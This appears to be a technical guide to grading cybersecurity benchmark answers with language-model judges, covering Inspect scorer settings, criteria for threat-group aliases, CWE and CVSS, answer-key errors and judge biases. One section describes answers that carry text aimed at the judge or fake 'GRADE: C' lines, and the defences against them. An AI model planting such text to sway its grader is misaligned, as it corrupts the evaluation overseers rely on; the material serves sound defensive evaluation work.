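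The older rule remains available as "mode". The sample code in the UK AI Security Institute's *Multiple Scorers* still uses it to show roughly how the built-in panels work, so a team that copies the code will get the older behaviour.

A panel needs one grading request per judge for every answer, so three judges make 600 requests for the team's 200 answers. The extra judges reduce errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Inspect stores the individual votes with each score, so the team can see how often the judges disagreed and on which questions.

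Alternatively, the team can list two scorers, each with its own judge, and Inspect then reports an accuracy for each. If these were 0.62 and 0.71, the gap would show that the choice of judge strongly affects accuracy on these questions, which a majority vote could hide. Tools that show a single number use the first scorer in the list unless the team names another.

### Using a fixed rule first

Inspect can also run a fixed rule before the judge. The `cascade` scorer, new in release 0.3.262, tries several scorers in order and stops as soon as one marks the answer correct. For questions about attacker names, the first scorer could check the answer against the agreed list of aliases. Answers that match would then skip the judge, which saves money and avoids mistakes the judge might make on easy cases.

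The first rule must almost never accept a wrong answer, because the answers it accepts aren't sent to the judge. Exact match is suitable, but a keyword search is not, because it also accepts answers that mention the keyword only to deny it. The Inspect framework records which stage decided each answer, so the team can check the rule's decisions and the judge's separately.

### Why the same answer can get a different grade

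The judge runs with its provider's default settings unless the team changes them. UK AISI warns that these often include a temperature above zero, for example 1.0, and no fixed seed. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and a fixed seed makes that randomness repeatable. With these defaults, the judge may accept a borderline answer in one run and reject it in the next.

`model_graded_qa` has no option for these settings, so the team has to configure the judge model first, setting the temperature to zero if the model accepts it. They then pass the model to the scorer or assign it to the grader role.

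GPT-6 Luna reasons internally before it replies, and Inspect drops the temperature setting, with a warning, whenever an OpenAI model does that. UK AISI's example therefore turns off internal reasoning to set the temperature to zero. The judge can still follow the default instructions and explain its grading in its visible reply, but the team may be giving up some accuracy for consistency. The team can check by testing both versions against expert grades. Inspect's interface for recent OpenAI models also doesn't accept a seed.

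A temperature of zero reduces the variation in grades but doesn't always remove it. UK AISI suggests running several epochs, which are complete passes over the questions, and checking how much the grades vary. But each epoch produces new answers, so some of that variation comes from the evaluated model. To measure only the judge's variation, the team can have the judge grade one stored set of answers several times.

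It should then compare the individual grades as well as the totals. Suppose the judge accepts 124 of 200 answers the first time and 121 the second. Accuracy falls only from 0.62 to 0.605, but if the judge changed eight grades from correct to incorrect and five the other way, 13 grades were unstable. Those 13 answers are a good place to look for vague criteria.

### Keeping the answer separate from the instructions

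The judge's prompt includes the evaluated model's answer, which the team didn't write. The answer might contain a sentence addressed to the judge, or a line that looks like a grade. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, because threat reports sometimes quote text from attackers, which can include instructions aimed at language models, and the evaluated model may repeat them.

As a first precaution, Inspect reads the last grade in the judge's reply. If an answer contains "GRADE: C" and the judge quotes it while reasoning, Inspect ignores the quotation because the judge's own grade comes later.

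The second is the random code, which is specific to each request and appears in every marker that the default templates put around a field. The prompt includes instructions to treat any marker-like text without the code as part of the surrounding field, and to treat the task and the submission as data to grade rather than instructions to follow. Inspect creates the code after the evaluated model has finished, so the answer can contain a marker with the right code only if the model guesses it. When the judge gets the full conversation, the heading of each message also includes the code.

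The third precaution is for custom templates, many of which still use the fixed markers from older versions of Inspect. Anyone can look these markers up, so Inspect alters any copies that appear in the question, answer, criterion or metadata. UK AISI calls this a partial defence. Inspect doesn't alter markers made with similar-looking characters, and the judge might still treat an altered marker as the end of the data. A team with its own template should add the random code to its markers and include the same explanation as the default templates.

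These measures help the judge tell which text is the answer, but a persuasive sentence inside the answer could still affect the grade. UK AISI doesn't report how often the measures fail.

These protections also have drawbacks. The code makes every grading prompt different, so Inspect can't reuse a stored reply from an earlier request. Re-scoring a log may therefore not reproduce the original grades exactly, even with the same judge. The default prompts are also about 150 tokens longer than before, which adds about 30,000 tokens across the team's 200 answers. A custom template that uses neither the code nor the conversation history avoids both drawbacks but loses the protection. Most teams would do better to keep the code and save the original log, which holds the evidence for each published grade.

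### How two other harnesses differ

The vitals package follows almost the same steps as Inspect, but small differences in the code can change a grade. In the June 2025 version, the solver's model also grades the answers unless the user supplies another model. The templates use fixed markers without a random code. The pattern finds a grade only on the last line of the judge's reply, so it misses the grade if the judge adds a closing remark on a new line.

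The pattern also accepts any word that begins with C, P or I. If a judge ended with "GRADE: Cannot be determined", vitals would take the C as the grade and count the answer as correct. Inspect's current rule for malformed grades is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

The judge in Berriche and colleagues' standardized audit pipeline copies out the tested model's answer and grades it in a single call, whereas with `model_graded_qa` the judge gives only its reasoning and a grade. When a grade is wrong, the copied answer shows whether the judge misread the reply or misjudged an answer it had read correctly. This extra step is most useful for letters, codes and names, because short free-text answers often have no single phrase to copy.

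## Writing reference answers and grading rules for security questions

A judge compares each answer with the criterion, so a bad criterion produces wrong grades however good the judge is. For example, one RedSage-Bench question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The right answer is 52 bytes, but the answer key has 60, so a judge that follows its instructions will mark 52 wrong.

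Most bad criteria are harder to spot. A vague criterion leaves the judge to decide how precise an answer must be, and an incomplete one may lead it to reject answers that an expert would accept. Other criteria were right when the team wrote them but have since gone out of date.

A good criterion often needs a comparison rule as well as a reference answer. Berriche and colleagues gave their judge such a rule for each task, along with the expected form of the answer. A team with open-ended questions can write such a rule into each question's criterion field.

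### Threat groups with several names

If the criterion is just "APT28", the judge has to identify Fancy Bear as the same group without help. It probably can for such a well-known group, but it may not recognise a name that a security company introduced last month. A better criterion would be: "APT28. Accept Fancy Bear and the other names listed here. Reject any other group, even a related one. If the answer mentions several groups, grade the one given as the final answer."

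The rule about related groups can change many grades. One CTIBench report describes a phishing campaign by SideCopy, and Llama-3.3 named Transparent Tribe. The benchmark's data lists the two groups as related, so this reply is wrong under the strict rule but earns credit under the lenient one. The audit compared both rules on CTIBench and also reported scores from AthenaBench, which uses a strict rule. These are the results for five of the ten models, in percent:

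| Model | CTIBench, strict | CTIBench, lenient | AthenaBench, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86 | 94 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 86 | 33 |
| Llama-3.3 | 44 | 70 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 32 | 62 | 14 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 12 | 20 | 21 |

Berriche and colleagues report that scores differ by up to 70 points across these rules. That figure is the gap between Llama-3.3's lenient score on CTIBench and its strict score on AthenaBench, so it compares results on 50 questions with results on 100 different ones. Only 26 of the 70 points come from grading the same replies leniently instead of strictly. The other 44 are the gap between the model's strict scores on the two benchmarks, which reflects differences in the questions and the rest of the pipeline. (With the standardized pipeline, Llama-3.3 scored 18% on AthenaBench instead of 0%.) On identical replies, the largest difference between the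 two rules was 30 points, for Qwen3.6.

Thirty points is still almost half of Qwen3.6's lenient score. According to the audit, the lenient rule credits both aliases and related groups, which a team should score separately. An alias is another name for the right answer, so it should count towards accuracy. A related group is a different answer, and a team that wants to give credit for it should publish that credit as a second figure.

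### Weakness categories at different levels

The CWE catalogue is a hierarchy. For example, CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. It falls under the much broader CWE-707, which covers many failures to clean up input or output, and it contains narrower categories such as CWE-80.

If the criterion is only "CWE-79", a program will reject both the narrower code and the broader one, and a judge might accept either. A better criterion is: "CWE-79. Accept a narrower category of cross-site scripting if the description supports it. Reject broader categories such as CWE-707." The same rule helps with answers in words. "The site doesn't check its input" is too broad because it is true of many flaws, and an analyst couldn't tell from it which one to fix.

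Sometimes the broader level is the right one. For attack techniques, Berriche and colleagues had their judge compare only the parent entries in MITRE ATT&CK. Cron comes under a broader entry there for scheduled tasks and jobs. In the Janicab example, the answer "scheduled tasks" is therefore correct at the parent level but too vague at the level of cron. The team can settle the grade by adding one sentence to its criterion, either "Any scheduled task is enough" or "The answer must name cron".

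### Severity vectors that differ in one setting

Two severity vectors can produce the same score for different reasons. The table shows three vectors under version 3.1 of the scoring system. In all three, the attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, and does serious damage to the affected system.

| Does the attacker need an account? | Does a user have to do something? | Score |
|---|---|---|
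| No | No | 9.8 |
| No | Yes | 8.8 |
| Yes, an ordinary one | No | 8.8 |

If the criterion for the second flaw is "8.8", the judge will also accept the third vector, which gets two settings wrong. That mistake could matter to a defender, because warning staff about suspicious files won't stop an attacker who only needs an account. Comparing whole vectors catches the error, but a vector with seven of its eight settings right then scores zero, just as a random one would.

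CTIBench and AthenaBench both measure the distance between scores, so neither would penalise the third vector here. They also report that distance differently. CTIBench gives the average distance, where lower is better. AthenaBench converts it to a percentage:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − average distance / 7.7)

An average error of one point therefore becomes 87%. The constant 7.7 is in the benchmark's configuration file but not in its paper, so readers of the paper can't reproduce the conversion.

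A program should compare complete vectors and ideally report both exact matches and the share of settings that match. For an open-ended question about how an attack works, the criterion should describe the settings that matter: "The answer must say both that the attacker needs no account and that a user has to open a file. Ignore any numerical score."

### Several valid mitigations

Suppose the team asks what the shipping company could have done to keep the intruders out of its VPN. The criterion "Require multi-factor authentication" is incomplete, because the company could also have allowed only its own registered laptops to connect. A judge that follows the criterion strictly will reject that answer.

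A longer list of acceptable answers helps, but the team is unlikely to think of everything, so it is better to include the test an answer must pass: "Correct if the answer names at least one control that would have stopped someone with a valid password from logging in. Examples are a second factor and a restriction to registered devices. General advice, such as staff training, is not enough."

Law examiners have the same problem, since a legal case often has more than one defensible solution. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on grading law exams and describes a judge that compared German case solutions with a reference solution. The judge disagreed with human graders most about presentation and results reached by a different line of reasoning. Nagl recommends sending the examiner any answer that takes an unforeseen approach. The team could do this by telling the judge to note in its reasoning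 any unlisted control, so that a person can review those answers.

The scoring rule also has to match the question. AthenaBench has models choose mitigation codes and scores their answers with F1, which is twice the number of codes found in both the answer and the key, divided by the number in the answer plus the number in the key. A model that gives one right code when the key has three gets 2/(1 + 3), or 0.5. That score is reasonable if the model was asked for every suitable mitigation, but too harsh if it was asked for one.

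### Facts that change

Vulnerability records change as vendors release patches and analysts revise their assessments. Suppose a threat report from March describes a flaw with no available patch, and the vendor releases one in April. If the question is "Is there a patch?" and the reference answer is "No", a model that correctly answers "Yes" based on newer information will lose credit.

The team should put the date or source in both the question and the criterion. It could ask, "According to the report, was a patch available when the report was published?" The criterion would be "No. Accept answers that also mention a later patch."

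Dating a reference answer isn't enough when sources disagree. The US National Vulnerability Database has two assessments of the flaw CVE-2021-42141. The database's own assessment rates the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, which gives a score of 9.8. The other, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rates only the damage to availability as high, which gives 7.5. CTIBench uses the first assessment as its answer, but the description that models receive supports the second, because it mentions only denial of service (making a system unavailable). A model that reasons well from the description will therefore be marked wrong.

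A question that tests knowledge of the record should specify whose assessment to give and as of what date. If the question tests reasoning from the description, an expert should check that the description supports the reference answer.

### Errors in published answer keys

Berriche and colleagues looked for errors in the answer keys of all eight benchmarks. They flagged a question when at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer that differed from the key. This produced 1,140 flags, including 795 in AthenaBench and 216 in SecEval. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions by searching authoritative sources such as vulnerability databases and official standards.

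| GPT-5.4's finding | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key was wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key was right | 653 | 65.4% |
| The key and the models' answer were both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

The 23.8% is the precision of the flagging method, the share of checked flags that turned out to be errors in the key. It isn't the share of wrong answers in the benchmarks, because the auditors chose questions on which many models disagreed with the key, and wrong keys should be much more common among those. A stricter threshold would also have changed the precision, even with the same keys. For example, requiring 75% of the models to agree would have left only 405 flags.

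Dividing the 238 errors by all 48,662 questions gives about 0.5%, but that isn't a reliable error rate either. The auditors didn't check the unflagged questions, and their method misses errors that most models share and questions on which the models gave many different wrong answers.

The checker, GPT-5.4, can make mistakes too. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions. They confirmed 46, found two wrong, and could not settle the other two from the cited sources. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models whose answers were used to flag questions, so it could have helped to flag a question by mistake and then repeated the mistake when checking the flag.

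The method is still an easy way to find questions worth rereading. The team could run several models on its 200 questions and have an expert review each question where most of the models contradict the criterion. It shouldn't adopt the majority answer automatically, since the criterion was right in about two thirds of the cases that GPT-5.4 checked.

### SecBench's grading agent

SecBench shows how much of the grading is left to the judge model when it gets only a reference answer. Jing and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini as the judge, as a compromise between performance and cost. Their "grading agent" is a single prompt that describes the task as helping to grade a student's answers in a network security exam. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 based on how it differs from the reference answer, which would earn full marks.

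The prompt has no description of what a 4 or a 7 means and no instructions for handling aliases, alternative solutions or false claims. The judge must return only the score, so there is no written reasoning to check.

The reference answer to the email encryption question mentions three data protection laws and lists symmetric, asymmetric and end-to-end encryption as the common methods. A security engineer might instead name S/MIME and OpenPGP, two widely used standards for encrypting email, and not mention any law. That answer could be more useful than the reference but shares few details with it, so one judge could reasonably give it a 9 and another a 5.

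One published result also looks suspicious. Llama-3-70B averaged 69.48 on the Chinese short-answer questions but only 20.62 on the English ones, where the much smaller Llama-3-8B averaged 73.12. There are only about 80 English questions, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The averages don't show whether the model's replies, the harness or the judge caused it.

### A reference answer or a list of required points

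The main alternative to a single reference answer is a rubric, a list of points that an answer has to include. The best evidence on whether rubrics help comes from outside cybersecurity.

Nagl reports an experiment in which GPT-5 graded German law exams. The examiner's grading scheme improved its agreement with human graders more than a sample solution did, and providing both worked best. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the two documents together raised agreement from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. However, the same additions made GPT-5.1's grades worse, and the experiment used only 87 exam scripts.

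Other work suggests that judge models can apply an expert's list about as consistently as experts can. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several judge models decided whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each point. On the same kind of scale, the two better judges' agreement with the experts was about 0.60, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.59.

Each point should be simple enough to be either present or absent. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between judges and people was about 20 percentage points higher when each point was graded as met or unmet than when partial credit was also allowed. Some of that gain is automatic, because fewer grades leave fewer ways to disagree. Even with two grades, a judge may be too strict about points that an answer only partly covers. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found this in three judges. They agreed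 89–98% of the time when human graders considered a point unmet, but they also rejected points that the humans accepted. Splitting a compound point into separate facts should reduce this problem.

The judge probably doesn't need a separate request for each point. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026) compared several ways of applying a rubric to essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. Putting the whole rubric into one prompt worked best overall, while breaking it into weighted sub-criteria consistently did worse. The paper's headline result, a 9 to 25 point reduction in grading error, is weaker evidence for using a single prompt, because the baseline judge models also received the whole rubric in one prompt. However, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites work on essays and instruction following in which separate requests tended to help and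 more complex rubrics did worse.

A rubric can also miss an error that ruins an answer. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a judge model given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis awarded three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given the same judgments 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A security rubric should therefore list disqualifying errors as well as required points. For example, an answer about containing an attack might include every required step but also an instruction to wipe the machine before saving the evidence.

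### One answer under both criteria

Suppose the team also asks how the intruders got from the shipping company's VPN to its file servers. The evaluated model answers, "After signing in to the VPN, they got hold of an administrator's password and used remote desktop to reach the file servers."

The team's reference answer is "They stole an administrator's password from the memory of a workstation and used it to open remote desktop sessions on the file servers." A judge given only this reference would probably return a C, because the answer being graded describes the same sequence of events and doesn't contradict the reference.

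Now suppose the team replaces the reference with three required points:

| Required point | Does the answer include it? |
|---|---|
| They obtained an administrator's password | Yes |
| They took it from a workstation's memory | No |
| They used remote desktop to reach the file servers | Yes |

If all three points are required, an answer that includes two of them is incorrect and scores 0. If the score is the share of points included, the answer scores 0.67. The same answer can therefore score 1, 0.67 or 0, even if the judge applies the criterion correctly.

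The right score depends on what the team wants to measure. An analyst cleaning up after this attack needs to know that the password came from a workstation's memory, because other passwords on that machine may also be compromised. The second point belongs on the list if the question is meant to test for that detail, but requiring it makes the score too low if the question is only meant to test whether the model followed the sequence of events. The team has to decide which it wants when writing the list, before the judge starts grading.

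The decision can noticeably change accuracy. If ten of the 124 accepted answers lacked a detail the team considers essential, requiring that detail would lower the score from 0.62 to 0.57.

Lists take longer to write. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark that took about three hours of expert time per question, including the rubric. At that rate, the team's 200 questions would take about 600 hours, although short questions about threat reports should take much less time. A list is most useful when an answer has several parts. A reference answer and a comparison rule are enough for a question with a one-word answer.

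### Changing a criterion after grading has started

Reading real answers almost always exposes gaps in the criteria, such as a missing alias or a valid mitigation that nobody thought of. Nagl recommends finalizing the rubric before grading, recording any later correction as a new version, and regrading every answer on the changed points. The team can regrade stored answers, and should do so for every model it is comparing. Otherwise, one model might get credit for an alias that was marked wrong in another model's answer.

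The team should also check whether a new wording is better by comparing it with the old one on answers that experts have graded. Higher agreement among judges doesn't show that the wording has improved, because a clearer rule can make every judge repeat the same mistake. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying a rubric without human grades made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

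## Known judge errors and how to choose a judge model

A judge that has a reference answer usually grades short factual answers about as well as a person does. It makes more mistakes on specialist questions and long answers. Those mistakes often go in one direction, so they don't cancel out over 200 questions.

Much of the research on judges tests pairwise preference, in which the judge is given two answers and picks the better one. The team's judge grades one answer at a time as right or wrong. An error that is large in pairwise grading may be small in single-answer grading, so it matters which kind a study tested.

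### Random and systematic errors

Some errors are random. Suppose the judge accepts a particular wrong answer in 20% of runs. If the team grades that answer five times and takes the majority, the chance of accepting it falls to about 6%.

Suppose the judge accepts another wrong answer in 90% of runs because it treats a login item and a cron job as the same thing. The majority of five grades will then be wrong about 99% of the time. Repeated grading only reveals the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Setting the temperature to zero has the same limitation.

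There is little published evidence on how much grades vary between runs in cybersecurity evaluations. The errors described below are mostly systematic, so running the same judge more times won't remove them.

### Accepting fluent but wrong answers

If the criterion doesn't identify the point an answer must get right, the judge may give a wrong answer credit for using the right vocabulary and mentioning relevant facts.

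In an extreme case, the Polish exam study *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), the judge gave high marks to three legal judgments that the examiners had failed, according to Nagl's review. However, these were long documents, and a two-sentence answer about a VPN has less room for polished writing.

A newer judge was also too lenient on shorter answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters used a scale from 0 to 2 to grade a small model's answers to students' questions about policies. The judge's prompt included three graded examples. For correctness, the judge's average was 1.442 and the humans' was 1.240, a gap of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Their agreement on individual answers was only 0.144, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

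The same judge did better at rating whether the retrieved policy text supported each answer. Its average score was within 0.035 of the human average, and agreement was 0.400. The judge had that text in its prompt, which probably helped.

### Rejecting correct answers in different words

A judge can also be too strict. It may treat every detail in the reference answer as a requirement and reject a correct answer that leaves one out.

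*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives a clear example, using questions about legislation that have official answers. Two of its authors graded GPT-4o's replies by hand and compared their grades with the judge's. The table shows each combination of human and judge grades as a percentage of all replies.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

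The judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of replies, but it marked 62.1% correct while they marked 72.0% correct, so the raw accuracy was about 10 points too low. It rejected 15% of the answers that the humans considered right (10.8/72.0) and accepted 3% of those they considered wrong (0.9/28.0).

Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference, such as "scheduled tasks" instead of "cron job". The human graders weren't legal specialists, and an expert might have agreed with the judge on some of these.

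### Questions that the judge can't answer itself

Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out whether a claim is true. If it has the same misconception as the evaluated model, it will accept the mistake. A judge that is reliable in one subject may therefore be poor in another.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two judges on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark. The table shows Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose grades are unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

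| Judge | Subject | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, were worse at biology, and their grades were much less informative about Gemma 3's biology answers than about Qwen's. Gemma 4's relationship to Gemma 3 is unlikely to be the main cause, because Mistral Large is unrelated to Gemma 3 and had the same problem. A judge can therefore pass a test on one model's answers and still be unreliable on another's.

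Computer architecture is closer to cybersecurity. In *QuArch* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked free-text answers right or wrong and matched the experts' consensus 89.4% of the time. The paper compares this with the 90.9% of answers on which two experts agreed without needing a third, and concludes that the judge is suitable.

That comparison makes the judge look better than it should. When two experts disagreed and a third decided, one of the first two still matched the consensus, so the average expert matched it about 95% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, though, because each expert's own vote was part of the consensus.

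### How much a reference answer helps

With a reference answer, the judge can compare two texts instead of relying on its own knowledge. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge given the correct answers to factual questions agreed with a human annotator 98.0% of the time on questions with one answer, 99.3% on questions with several, and 100% on ambiguous questions. The judge's prompt said to focus on the final answer and allow reasonable synonyms. One annotator checked 50 replies per model for each type of question. Because the questions were factual, the results are good evidence for simple facts but not for explanations.

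The judge in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* agreed with security experts more often about which of two answers was better when it had documents the experts had selected. These documents should also help a judge grade answers as right or wrong, though the size of the gain could differ.

A judge can't catch every false statement from a reference answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an answer based on three retrieved passages. The judge flagged an error only after it saw the passages, because nothing in the answer looked wrong. A team that wants to penalise invented details should therefore show the judge the threat report.

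Giving a judge more material doesn't always improve its grading, though. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested judges on answers to financial questions, some of which were vague. The stronger judge accepted 4 of 70 wrong answers to vague questions when it didn't have the underlying data, and 28 of 70 when it did. One likely reason is that a figure in the answer also appeared in the data, so the answer looked verified even though it answered a different question. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs repeating.

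In a separate comparison, adding a data dictionary to explain the data improved the same judge's grades on 9 of 13 questions and worsened none. A threat report could mislead a judge in a similar way. If a report mentions both a phishing email and a VPN login, the judge could accept an answer that names the email because it appears in the text, even if the intruders got in through the VPN. The criterion should specify which event the question is about.

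### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Some judges ignore a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones of the same type, such as another person's name. The judges were supposed to grade against whatever reference they received, so an answer that matched the replacement should have passed and the original answer should have failed.

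These are the percentages of correct grades on a set of science questions, with replacements chosen at random:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |

Half the answers should have passed and half should have failed, so guessing would score about 50%, and GPT-4o did no better. The most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the replaced reference. When the replacement was something the judge already treated as correct, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. This suggests that the judges could do the task but graded by what they already treated as correct instead of by the reference.

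Changing the prompt helped only partly. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on these questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points. Reasoning first reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible replacements, which are closer to what a real evaluation might contain. Inspect's default instruction to reason first is therefore still a sensible choice.

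Lee and colleagues also found smaller drops for facts that change quickly, probably because the judges held weaker beliefs about them. This suggests that the risk is lower for questions about recent vulnerabilities than for questions about famous attacks. If the team's report attributes a famous attack to a different group from the one most articles name, an older judge may reject the answer that the report supports.

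A judge that ignores a wrong reference sometimes gives the right grade by accident. The team would still want to know about the wrong reference, so it should instruct the judge to grade against the criterion and mention any disagreement in its reasoning.

### Favouring its own answers

Self-preference means that a judge scores its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. It can also favour answers from related models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style and the data used in the judge's later training both influence self-preference. Shared misconceptions are another likely cause. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), judges were particularly likely to favour their own wrong answers on questions they handled badly.

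The most relevant measurements come from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve judges decided whether answers met individual requirements, which is close to right-or-wrong grading. In two of the three benchmarks, a program could check each requirement, so the researchers knew which answers had really failed. They calculated this ratio for each judge:

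ratio = share of its own failures that the judge accepts / average share of unrelated models' failures that it accepts

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code-writing tasks, where the judge decided whether a program passed a test, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On tests of following instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.3, and only two were clearly above 1.

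GPT-5 graded 97% of the code requirements correctly, so it rarely accepted unrelated models' failures. Accepting even a modest share of its own failures would therefore produce a high ratio. Its own failures may also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but it was zero in the easiest group.

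On a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general strictness would predict. Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of almost 11 points, while Llama 4 Maverick showed none. These figures use a majority vote by five models as the standard, rather than doctors' judgments. Llama 4 Maverick was one of the five, and the others included models related to GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B, so the figures probably understate self-preference. A bonus of 4.6 points, or 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, would be enough to reverse the order of two models that scored 0.62 and 0.65.

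On the instruction-following benchmark, Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they graded answers separately. Studies of judges choosing between answers therefore show the direction of the bias in separate grading but probably overstate its size. The effect of reasoning is less clear. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues saw no such benefit on instruction following.

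Inspect's fallback to self-grading is a risk for these reasons, even when each question has a precise criterion.

### Length, layout and confident tone

Lee and colleagues list earlier work in which judges favoured long answers, neat formatting and answers that expressed no doubt. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents respond to security incidents, cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that judges can give higher scores to longer or more structured answers.

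These effects may be weaker in right-or-wrong grading because the judge isn't comparing a long answer with a shorter one. But a long answer that lists five possible ways into a network is more likely to include the right one, and a lenient judge may accept it. A judge that treats doubt as an error might reject a hedged answer such as "probably through the VPN". Neither effect has been measured well on short cybersecurity answers.

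The team could run a small test of whether style affects the judge's grades. It would take 20 wrong answers, rewrite each to be longer and more confident without changing its claims, and have the judge grade both versions. Any answer that passes only after rewriting shows that style affected the grade. The team could then add hedging to 20 correct answers and check how many fail. In both tests, it should repeat the grading a few times so that it doesn't mistake random variation for an effect of style.

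### Panels whose members make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, perhaps because they are trained on similar data, so a panel of them may be little more accurate than a single judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families a reading task. For each pair of sentences, the judge decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

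effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of judges, and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7, and a panel of similar judges could not exceed about 2.6, however many it had.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel, with 84.2% against 77.7% on one and 91.2% against 88.7% on the other. Changing the prompt or temperature made little difference to the number of effective votes.

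The task deliberately included items on which people disagree, so judges should make fewer errors when they have a clear reference answer, and the correlation between their errors could also differ. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem on a test of preferences, where ten judges with freely downloadable weights provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

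Panels can still be useful despite these results. Kohli notes that earlier work in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. But a team can't know which judge is best until it has compared several judges' grades with those of experts. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a vote by five judges from different families also reduced self-preference on the instruction-following benchmark, with equal or better accuracy, but didn't remove it.

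To measure a single model's accuracy, the team would probably gain more from expert grades than from two extra judges. A panel of judges is more useful for comparing models when one of them is related to a possible judge. Some grades still need checking even when all the judges agree.

### The evidence from cybersecurity

SecRespond reports the most encouraging results. Its three judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro) graded the agents' work at a series of checkpoints, and none gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family. A security expert graded ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. Agreement between the judges and the expert was 0.94 on a measure that penalises large differences most, and the judges were slightly stricter.

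That is much better than the agreement in *Unjamming Deferrals*, but there was only one expert. The grades were also points on a scale, and the final score was the average of three judges' grades, so the results don't show how often a single judge would wrongly accept or reject a short answer.

Nobody seems to have measured all the main judge errors on short free-text answers about threat reports. Dev and colleagues list cybersecurity among the specialised fields where judge models are weakest, but they didn't test it. They advise benchmark developers to compare a judge with subject experts before using it.

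### A procedure for choosing a judge

The team can start with three or four candidates and narrow them down:

1. Exclude the evaluated models and their relatives. Relatives include models that another developer has adapted, so a Qwen judge isn't independent of RedSage-Qwen3.
2. Test each candidate's knowledge. The team can have the candidates answer a sample of its questions without seeing the criteria. A model that gets many wrong is likely to miss the same mistakes in other models' answers.
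3. Check that each candidate will read security content. The team should choose the answers with the most sensitive material, such as malware commands or exploit code, and count how many the candidate refuses to grade.
4. Compare the remaining candidates with expert grades on the same answers. These should include fluent wrong answers, correct answers in unusual words and answers from every evaluated model. The team should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.
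5. Fix the version. Berriche and colleagues recommend keeping the judge model, prompt and decoding settings the same, and recording the exact model ID and run time for closed models.
6. Compare the costs of the candidates that passed.

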